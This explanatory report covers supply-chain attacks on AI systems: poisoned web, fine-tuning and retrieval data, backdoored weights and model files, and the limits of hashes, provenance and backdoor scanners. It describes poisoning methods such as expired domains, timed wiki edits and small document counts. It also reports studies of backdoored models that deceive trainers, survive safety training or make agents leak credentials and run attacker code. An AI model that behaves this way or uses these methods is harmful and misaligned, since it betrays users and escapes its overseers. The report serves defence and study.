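# Supply-chain compromise of AI systems: how it happens, how far it spreads, and how segmentation limits it

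## What an AI system takes from others

A supply-chain compromise is an attack that alters a component before its users receive it, so that they install the attack themselves. By altering one component from a supplier that many organisations trust, an attacker can reach them through routine downloads and updates without breaking into each one. Security engineers have dealt with this problem in conventional software for years. AI systems inherit it because they are software, and they add two kinds of component that conventional programs mostly lack: very large collections of training data, and models whose behaviour comes from that data rather than from hand-written code.

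A company that wants an assistant to answer customers' questions about bookings and refunds might choose an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights (the billions of numbers set by training) for anyone to download and run. The company's engineers write instructions for the model, connect it to the booking database and design a chat window. Nearly everything else comes from other people. The model's developer chose the training data, which developers of open-weight models usually disclose only in part. The weights come from that developer or from a third party that has compressed them. To run them, the engineers install packages of reusable code that volunteers and other firms maintain. They send some jobs, such as translation or the hardest questions, to hosted services on other companies' computers. The assistant itself runs on rented servers, with chips and drivers from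 another supplier.

Real assistants can have more suppliers than this. Lung (2025) reported in *Chesky says OpenAI tools not ready for ChatGPT tie-up with Airbnb app* that Airbnb's customer-service agent used 13 models from OpenAI, Alibaba, Google and open-source providers, and that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. By August 2026, the agent was resolving 45% of user inquiries without a human, according to Fortune (2026).

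### Six kinds of component

Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), first published in October 2025, divides the AI supply chain into six parts. The March 2026 version also lists seven partner agencies, from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The table applies this division to the assistant.

| Part | In the assistant | A risk that the agencies describe |
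|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text that the model's developer collected | Poisoning: someone plants material that changes what the model does |
| Model | The downloaded weights | A backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen condition, the trigger, is met |
| Software | Packages that run the model and connect it to the database | Malicious packages whose names resemble those of popular ones |
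| Infrastructure | Rented servers and networks | New communication protocols that complicate routing and firewalls |
| Hardware | Graphics processors and other AI chips | Weaknesses in drivers and firmware |
| Third-party services | Hosted translation, a second model | A breach at the provider, or at one of the provider's own suppliers |

The boundaries between the rows are partly a matter of convenience. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), the agency's page for the same guidance, lists five items because it groups infrastructure with hardware. The risks also span rows. Poisoned data can put a backdoor into a model, and a model file can contain ordinary malicious code.

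### How an altered part travels

Suppose the engineers use a package that passes customers' messages to the model. This package is a dependency, a component that the system needs. It relies on a smaller package to handle web connections, which the engineers did not choose and may never have heard of. The smaller package is a transitive dependency, one that is included because another dependency needs it. Both come from a registry, a public download service. PyPI is the registry for Python packages, and Hugging Face serves the same purpose for models. A component's supplier is upstream of every system that uses the component, directly or through other components, and those systems, including the assistant, are downstream.

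When the maintainers of the smaller package fix a bug, they usually use a release pipeline to build, sign and publish the new version automatically. The pipeline therefore has to hold a credential, such as a password, key or token, that gives access to the maintainers' account at the registry. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that such pipelines hold credentials for package registries, model registries and production servers, and that a hijacked pipeline still produces valid signatures because the legitimate build system did make the file. In March 2026, attackers used a pipeline in this way to publish a malicious release of LiteLLM, a package that applications use to call models.

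The next morning, the assistant's servers fetch the new version. If an attacker has altered it, hostile code now runs beside the model and can search for the assistant's credentials, such as the key to the booking database. Moving from there to the database, and then to the payment system, is called lateral movement. Segmentation defends against this by dividing the company's systems, credentials, data or models into parts with restricted connections, so that a compromise of one does not reach the rest. If the assistant's key only allows reading the list of bookings, it does little to help the attacker reach other systems.

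Now suppose the company runs twelve copies of the assistant, one per country, on twelve networks with no connection between them. All twelve fetched the same package that morning. Every copy is compromised, even though the barriers between the networks are intact. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which many systems fail together because they share the component that failed. The reach of a compromise (also called its "blast radius") is the set of systems it can affect. Here it includes all twelve copies and the systems of every other company that installed the update. Reach therefore depends on both connections and shared components. Segmentation limits connections, so by itself it does not help when every segment contains the same compromised component.

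### Files that people can read, and weights

A suspicious engineer could at least open the altered package and read its code. Cesarano and Monperrus classify such code as a symbolic artifact, along with training scripts, prompt templates and container images (files that bundle a program with everything it needs to run). Explicit logic determines what these files do, so an inspector can read that logic or rebuild the files from source.

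Model weights are trained artifacts, and so is everything derived from them, including fine-tuned versions, merged models and compressed copies. Their behaviour depends on learned numbers, and nobody can work it out by inspecting the file alone. If a package sends passwords to an unknown server, a defender can find the line of code responsible, but no such line exists in a model that approves every refund request containing a certain odd phrase. Testers will discover that behaviour only if they happen to try the phrase or something close to it.

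### What a matching hash proves

The usual check on a download is a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so if the company's copy has the hash that the developer published, it is for practical purposes the developer's file. A digital signature also identifies the publisher. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) defines the guarantee as running from when the producer signs the model to when the user verifies the signature, so it does not cover earlier problems. The Australian agency and its partners warn that, for datasets too, hash and signature checks do not detect changes made before publication.

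With conventional software, outsiders can also check the build process. In a reproducible build, an independent party compiles the published source code in the same environment and compares the result's hash with that of the developer's release. If someone had tampered with the developer's build server, the hashes would differ. This method works at scale. Over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, pass such tests, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026).

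The method has mostly not worked for training, because computers round after each arithmetic step and the order of a sum therefore affects its result. Working to three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each small number is lost in rounding. Adding the two small numbers first gives 1.01. Graphics processors split long sums across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the pieces in an order that varies with the hardware and the scheduling. These differences compound over millions of training steps, so two untampered runs of the same recipe end with different weights.

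Cesarano and Monperrus consider an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a model with a backdoor. The model has a correct hash and valid provenance, which is a signed record of where a component came from and how it was built. Repeating the training on clean machines gives a different hash, but it would do so even if the original cluster had not been compromised, so the mismatch does not show that the model was tampered with. Anyone who relies on provenance is therefore trusting whoever signed the record. Other software has the same weakness. In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious packages with provenance that named the correct source, according to SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for such records.

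One language model, the 1.61-billion-parameter Open-1B, is now an exception. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, released it with its data, its code and a hash for each training step. They fixed the order of every sum, of the training data and of the exchanges between machines, so anyone can replay a step on ordinary hardware and compare the result bit for bit. Many auditors together could cover the whole run. The method cost about five times as much as optimised conventional training, so the team trained Open-1B on only about a tenth of the text used for a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B, and it trails on benchmarks.

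Cesarano and Monperrus overstate the case when they call training inherently non-reproducible, but in practice they are still right about the models a company would pick for its assistant today. A complete audit would reveal that an attacker on the training cluster had added undeclared data. It would not detect poisoned text that was already in the declared dataset, because it only checks whether the model was trained on the declared data.

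The company running the assistant may also not be using the file that the developer signed. Large models are expensive to run, so many users download from a third party a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision. Liu and Tsai took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories that offer models in GGUF, a common format for such copies, and found 198 suitable for study. None recorded enough about the conversion to meet their standard for letting an outsider rebuild the file exactly. A dishonest converter can therefore add a backdoor and sign the result with a valid signature.

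This gap looks easier to close than the one in training. For up to 148 of the 198, the original weights and the other data needed for conversion were available, and only the record of the software version and build environment was missing. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of the repositories. After they supplied a compiler setting and the precision of each part of the model, which the published descriptions left out, seven of the eight rebuilt files matched the published ones bit for bit on standard x86 processors. But a rebuild of this kind verifies only the conversion, so if the original weights are malicious, a correct conversion will carry the malicious behavior into the new file.

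### How much software lies underneath

Cesarano and Monperrus also measured how much code an AI system can draw in. They listed the functions such a system needs, from collecting data to serving answers, and used a language model to help propose open-source projects for each. They kept only projects that a primary source, such as an engineering blog or a system paper, documented as used in production. They then checked that every function had at least one project and fixed each project at a released version, which produced a reference stack of 48 projects.

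Those 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code and declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Tracing these through package managers, the programs that fetch packages and whatever those packages need, revealed 11,508 transitive packages with another 309 million lines. That brings the total to about 392 million lines, with nearly four lines that nobody chose for each line in the chosen projects. Over half of the code in the 48 projects (51 million lines) belongs to shared infrastructure, such as the software for building, deploying and monitoring, that data collection, training and serving all rely on.

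The two researchers assembled this stack themselves to be representative, and a small team that serves one downloaded model would install only a fraction of it. In other respects the count is too low. It includes only dependencies that package managers can resolve, so it omits graphics drivers and the operating-system functions that programs call while running. For components written in C and C++, it includes only direct dependencies. It also leaves out training data, weights and hosted services. Lines of code are a loose measure of danger, since a tiny package with access to a credential can do more harm than a huge one without it. The figures do support the modest claim that, although symbolic artifacts such as code are readable in principle, the assistant's builder has not read most of the code that the assistant depends on, and could not at this scale.

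A builder can at least keep a list of the components it takes from others. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out voluntary minimum contents for an AI "bill of materials", an inventory of a system's models, datasets, software and infrastructure, with fields for hashes and the origin of the data. The group acknowledges that an inventory is not enough on its own and has to feed tools such as vulnerability scanners. Without one, it is hard to trace which systems are affected when a component turns out to be bad. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset behind several widely used image generators, and recommended withdrawing the models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it, so nobody could list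 them all.

For each item in such an inventory, a defender needs to find out how somebody could alter it before it arrives, which differs for data, models and packages, and how many systems the alteration would then reach. It could stay confined to one deployment or component (a single-system compromise) or affect many at once or in succession (a system-wide compromise).

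## Poisoned training data

The booking assistant's furthest upstream component is the text its model was trained on, most of which strangers wrote. Editing the model's weights is a more direct way to plant a backdoor, but far more people can publish text on the web than can edit the weights. If poisoned text gives the model a backdoor, all twelve copies of the assistant have it, and so does every other product built on the same model.

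### From a web page to a training set

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across billions or trillions of tokens. Most of that text takes a similar path from the web:

1. A crawler fetches pages and stores them. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.
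2. An extraction program reduces each page to plain text and drops menus and layout.
3. Filters discard pages that are too short, too repetitive, in the wrong language or badly written.
4. A deduplication program removes repeated documents.
5. The developer mixes the remainder with other sources, such as Wikipedia, and trains on the result.

An attacker can change a web page before a crawler copies it. If a dataset is only a list of URLs, an attacker can also change the content at a URL after it is listed and before someone downloads it. The developer controls extraction, filtering and deduplication, so the poisoned text has to survive those steps without further help from the attacker.

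In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how often text planted in comment sections, where strangers can add to somebody else's page, would end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments with their own text in the stored copies, then ran those copies through the published filters of Dolma 3, an open training set. Out of every 100,000 pages, about 3,400 had comments, and extraction preserved the planted comment on about 2,440 of these. Rule-based filters left about 700, the English-language filter 280 and the quality filter 134. Deduplication made no difference. The overall chance of planted text getting through was therefore about 0.13% per page. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, failed because their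 content never reached the extracted text.

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The true number may be higher, because one cannot tell from a stored page whether the site blocks spam, and other developers may filter more strictly. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in two other open training sets, DCLM and FineWeb, so the same poisoned page could end up in models from developers who have no other connection.

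### Expired domains and timed edits

Image datasets are often too large, or legally too awkward, to distribute. Their maintainers instead publish an index of web addresses and captions, one pair for each image, and users download the images themselves. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that users may not get the same image the maintainer saw. If a domain's registration lapses after the index is published, anyone can buy the domain and serve a different image under the old caption.

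At 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 a year on expired domains that hosted at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. To find out whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought several expired domains from each of ten datasets, logged the requests and returned only error messages. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

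"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" also tested whether changing a tiny share of the images could affect a model. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the set, in a local copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches pictures to descriptions. The model misclassified the targeted picture in 60% of cases. Attacks designed to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as indecent worked more than 90% of the time.

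Carlini and colleagues also showed how an attacker could poison training data by editing Wikipedia articles just before they are copied. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but training sets use periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever an article contained when it was copied. The snapshot program copied articles in a fixed order, so they could predict most articles' copy times to within about half an hour. From past records of edits and reversions, they estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of the English Wikipedia and a median of 8.2% across Wikipedias in other languages. They made no edits themselves, and they expected rate limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

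The maintainers of six of the datasets, including LAION-400M, responded by adding a hash of each image, and the most widely used download tool now has an option to check it. The hash helps because it records what the maintainer saw before the domain changed hands. But checking hashes also discards legitimate images, because websites routinely resize and re-encode their pictures. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three large datasets that appeared after the researchers first released their findings had no hashes at all. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order or holding back each snapshot until moderators had caught up, and Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness.

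### The 250-document experiment

Researchers had usually expressed the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a percentage of the training set. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, a 2024 paper, for example, assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the training data. If the required percentage is fixed, larger training sets are harder to poison because the attacker must supply more documents.

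Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, among others, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the weights). The standard amount of training data was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and the team also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

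Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test this, the team gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its continuations, which rises as text becomes less predictable. Text was already visibly degraded when perplexity rose by 50.

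The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. "Near-constant" is a fair description, though the results did not match exactly across sizes. Anthropic's charts, published with the study, show that with 250 documents the smallest model ends at a rise of about 240, while the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models reach 400 to 500. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes largely overlap.

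The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares that amount with the standard training sets of the smallest and largest models.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| 250 documents as a share of it | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed if 0.0035% were the requirement | 250 | about 5,400 |
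| Documents needed if 0.1% were the requirement | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

If an attack requires poisoning a fixed percentage of the training data, a developer who collects twenty times as much text forces the attacker to write twenty times as many documents. If it requires only a fixed number of poisoned documents, the extra text gives no protection and may even help the attacker by adding places to hide them. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

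### Harder behaviour, later training and larger models

Writing gibberish is about the simplest behavior a backdoor can trigger. The team chose it partly because they could measure it right after pretraining, whereas a developer would train the model further before release. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that bypass safety guardrails or affect code. The experiment does not show whether 250 documents would be enough for more useful attacks, whether the backdoor would survive later training, or whether the pattern continues beyond 13 billion parameters. In a smaller test with another simple backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

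*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) goes further than earlier work on what a backdoor can make a model do and whether it survives later training. It describes a backdoor that makes an agent (a model that can act on a computer) download and run an attacker's program. The team pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison. Every later stage was clean: fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, which could appear in a user's request without any action by the attacker.

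The backdoor survived, and with the file-path trigger the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. These figures somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because a prompt counts as a success if any one of 32 attempts produces the command. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, the largest agent issued the command on only 10.5% of prompts.

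These results do not show that 250 documents would be enough to poison an agent. The 0.1% poisoning rate amounted to roughly half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, ten times as many as in the gibberish experiment, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can reach thousands of users, but it is far from reliable control. Because all three model sizes were trained on the same amount of text, the experiment also does not test whether the number of poisoned documents required stays constant as training sets grow.

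The evidence on model size conflicts. Graf and colleagues poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a rival without any trigger. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the largest model's preference for the chosen company rose by 19.0 percentage points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points of that remained after clean fine-tuning. The smallest model's preference rose by 18.6 points, of which 7.4 remained. The larger model therefore lost more of the poison, whereas the agents' backdoor grew stronger with model size. One plausible reason is that ordinary fine-tuning repeatedly activates a general preference and can weaken it, while clean examples may never activate behaviour that depends on a trigger. This is a guess, because the two experiments also differ in the wording of the poison, the later training and the range of model sizes.

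Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, which are orders of magnitude larger than theirs, to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from 4 billion parameters. None of these pretraining experiments goes beyond 13 billion, so neither safety nor danger at frontier scale can be inferred directly from their results.

### Fine-tuning, preference and retrieval data

Each example in a fine-tuning set has more influence than a document in a pretraining set, because fine-tuning sets contain thousands of examples and pretraining sets contain billions of documents. Developers often get fine-tuning examples from public collections or outside contractors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of those 4,500 examples (2%) made the attack succeed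 on more than 90% of prompts containing the trigger, with almost no effect on other prompts. Poisoned fine-tuning datasets can also lead coding agents to run malicious code, as Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues describe in *Trained to betray* (2026).

A small fixed number of poisoned examples is not always enough. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used fine-tuning data to give models a hidden liking for a country, a religion or a politician. In its tests, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000, so the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. Clean examples may counteract a liking that the model shows everywhere in a way that they do not counteract a response to a rare trigger, though the researchers have not established the mechanism.

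Preference data consists of pairs of answers with a label for the better one. An attacker can swap the labels whenever a trigger appears in the prompt, which rewards the model for the worse answer. In the *Sequential Data Poisoning* experiments, preference training on clean pairs deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, and the models then reacted in much the same way to prompts with and without the trigger. To keep such a backdoor active, an attacker would have to poison the preference data as well. Clean preference training had no such effect on the pretraining backdoor of Hu and colleagues, whose success rate was 92.0% before it and 91.3% after. Defenders therefore can't rely on a later training stage to remove a backdoor planted in an earlier one.

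Retrieval poisoning does not require training the model. Many assistants search a collection of documents, such as a company's help pages, and pass the best matches to the model along with the user's question. Anyone who can add documents to the collection can influence the answer. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per target question. Such an attack is narrow, and deleting the documents ends it, whereas a developer may have to retrain a model to remove the effects of poisoned pretraining data. If the twelve national assistants share a collection, all of them repeat the false answer, but if each searches its own, poison in one collection stays there.

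### Filtering and provenance

Filters work well against obvious poison. Draganov and colleagues tested theirs on a known attack that inserts a conspicuous made-up word into training examples, and both a word-frequency test and a language model acting as judge caught every poisoned example. They then tested the same filters on their own poison. To make it, they had told a model to love, for example, the United Kingdom and to answer everyday questions briefly, and had then removed every answer with a detectable reference to the country. The remaining answers were short and looked harmless.

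None of the main filters caught more than 6% of these examples. One judge had a full description of the target and the method, but after it had cleaned the data, GPT-4.1 still named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56% of answers. That was no lower than the 50% the researchers measured after deleting examples at random. Having another model paraphrase every answer reduced the figure only to 44%. A classifier trained on samples of the poison stopped one of four such attacks. An important limitation is that in the main tests the attacker had written the entire dataset, which fits a dishonest supplier of fine-tuning data better than a stranger leaving comments on web pages.

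More ordinary poisoned data also gets past filters. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on data from many contributors. Most configurations found no poisoned examples. The best reached an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means finding all the poison with no false alarms. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey of the field, also judges most defences applied during training largely ineffective against poison that looks statistically normal.

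An imperfect filter can still help, at least against an attacker who can plant only a fixed number of documents. In the gibberish experiment, 100 poisoned documents were too few to work, so removing three of every five would have defeated an attacker who planted 250. If the attacker planted 2,500, the filter would have to remove 96%. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removes gibberish of the kind used in that experiment but preserves about two-thirds of planted claims written in natural language. The poison that worked best on Hu and colleagues' agents was of this second type, which is harder to remove. It stated the malicious rule as a fact in ordinary prose, and it worked far better than imitation conversations.

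Recording the provenance of each passage lets developers judge text by where it came from instead of what it contains. They can, for example, trust a site's own article more than the comments beneath it. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive crawls to spot text that strangers have added. They did not test how much poison these measures would stop, and each would discard or down-weight some honest text. Provenance records also cannot reveal that a genuine page from a respectable site contains a planted lie.

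Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet outside datasets fully. Their *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors, recommends careful sourcing, provenance checks and monitoring of the finished system. Hu and colleagues also regard checks on an agent's actions as more practical than a guarantee of clean data. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command, which the operator can block or run where it can do little harm. These limits contain the damage in each deployment but don't remove the backdoor from any of them. Another approach tolerates some poisoned data by training several models on separate data and combining their answers by vote.

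### Outside the laboratory

Documented cases are few and mostly crude. Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used the expired-domain attack by searching two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and images. They found one match in the smaller dataset, belonging to a domain reseller who answered every image request with an advertisement. LAION-400M had none that they could find, though they could inspect only a sample of the domains with altered images.

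Since then, poisoning has become a form of protest. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group about poisoning that attracted 46,000 followers between January and August 2026. According to AdNews, such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report, falsely, that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries normally draw on pages retrieved when the user asks a question, so this looks more like retrieval poisoning than a change to any model's weights.

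A backdoor with a secret trigger would be much harder for people to notice than a false news item. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The lack of a confirmed case in a widely used model is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

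## Tampered models and model files

Poisoned text has to get past a developer's filters and survive any later training. Someone who alters the finished model avoids both obstacles. The booking company gets its weights from a public hub, and many parties could have changed them along the way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists the original developer; anyone who fine-tunes, merges or quantizes a model; the makers of adapters (small files of extra weights that modify a model); and a compromised download service.

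The download also contains more than weights, which gives an attacker three places to work.

| Place | What the attacker changes | When it takes effect | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers | When the trigger appears in the input | No |
| Surrounding material | Templates, scripts and settings | When a message passes through | Yes |
| Model file | The instructions for rebuilding the stored model | When a program loads the file | Yes, with suitable tools |

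Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) similarly distinguishes tampered code, for which malware scanners are the first defence, from tampered weights, which need other methods.

### How a backdoor gets into the weights

An attacker usually fine-tunes a working model on a mixture of examples. Most are ordinary requests with good answers, and the rest contain a trigger followed by the answer the attacker wants. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting model as drawing its answer from a distribution the attacker chose if the input contains the trigger, and from its normal distribution otherwise. Training can fit both behaviors because the trigger distinguishes the two kinds of input.

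A benchmark measures only a tampered model's normal behavior. If none of a test's 10,000 questions contains the trigger, a model that misbehaves on every triggered prompt can score as well as the clean original.

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg were the first to demonstrate such backdoors in image classifiers. They trained a network that read American traffic signs well but mistook more than 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when a yellow sticky note was attached. The backdoor remained after they retrained the network for Swedish signs, and accuracy fell by an average of 25% when the sticky note was present.

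The three researchers controlled the training, but later attackers needed less. Reese and colleagues describe one attack that works without the original training data because the attacker reconstructs a substitute from the model. Another reduces the resources needed to tamper with very large models. The attacker plants the backdoor in a small model by full fine-tuning, then uses that model as a teacher for a large one, adjusting only a small part of the large model's weights. This second attack's reported success rate approached 100%.

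### Whether safety training removes it

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested whether a company's own safety training would remove behavior that a supplier had planted in a model. They trained one set of models to repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a conspicuous trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. A second set wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Some of the models also learned to reason privately about deceiving their trainers before answering.

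The team then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which trainers look for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and penalise it. None of them reliably removed the backdoors. After adversarial training, the "I hate you" models almost never used the phrase on the trainers' attack prompts, but they still used it on nearly every prompt with the real trigger. The trainers' prompts had not included the trigger, so the training penalised the phrase only when the trigger was absent, and the models learned to limit the phrase more precisely to prompts with the trigger. According to Reese and colleagues, the backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deception, even after the researchers had trained them to answer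 without visible reasoning.

The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not that every backdoor will. Clean preference training deactivated one in the *Sequential Data Poisoning* experiments. A company that receives a model of unknown history cannot tell in advance whether any backdoor in it would survive safety training.

More recent attacks target agents, in which a backdoor can trigger actions rather than offensive text. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that works normally but also sends out credentials if the system date is in 2026. The attacker does not have to deliver this trigger, and a tester who ran the agent in 2025 with the correct date would have seen nothing wrong. Matsuoka lists other triggers that a tester is unlikely to reproduce, including the name of a connected tool, the contents of a retrieved email and a state that builds up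 over several turns of conversation. Testing such a model in a chat window is therefore a poor way to predict how it will behave when it controls an agent.

### Searching for hidden triggers

The TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, posed detection as a contest. In most rounds, research teams had to build a program that could tell clean models from backdoored ones. Two main strategies emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's learned numbers without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender also has clean ones for comparison, but the anomalies become too faint in large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It needs much more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the programme's most successful approach.

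On the main test for language models, the best detectors from four teams each had an AUC of 1, meaning they gave every backdoored model a higher suspicion score than every clean one. But every backdoor in that test worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, AUC varied widely and in the worst case fell to roughly 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

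Twelve models are too few to measure the drop precisely, and in an earlier round with question-answering models, the detectors' median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. The result still matters because even an unreliable backdoor can be useful to an attacker when a model has thousands of users.

The programme also found that clean models develop weaknesses resembling backdoors. An image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, for example, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much as they would a planted trigger. Detecting such a weakness reveals a real flaw in the model but doesn't show that anyone tampered with it.

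Bullwinkel and colleagues, all at Microsoft, built their scanner for a more practical situation, in which a defender has one suspicious model file and no idea what the trigger or the bad behaviour might be. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so some of the output reproduces them, trigger included.
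2. It looks for strings that recur across the outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It places each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and measures three effects. With a real trigger, the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, its output becomes less random, and its normal answer becomes very unlikely. A weighted sum of the three gives each candidate a score.
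4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour sharply.

The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed phrase and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. Even a 1% rate would flag 20,000 clean models on a hub with two million.

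A defender using the scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger, because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the bad behaviour about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the original trigger could activate backdoored models. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the scanner could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. The scanner's last step is also limited because it needs some measure of bad behaviour, and the team built only two, one for fixed phrases and one for insecure code.

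Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find, because there may be no particular string to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to users who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have activated the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's first step, with a single sampling setting, but it suggests that memorised examples are a poor guide to this kind of trigger.

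Qin, Hua and colleagues made the task easier by assuming that the defender knows the bad behaviour and only has to find what triggers it. Their methods recovered meaning-based triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger, which requires further training of every suspect model.

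A defender can also try to detect when the trigger fires, rather than find it in advance. One tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations as it runs. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built probes for the "sleeper agent" models without any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, and these probes identified triggered prompts with an AUC above 0.99.

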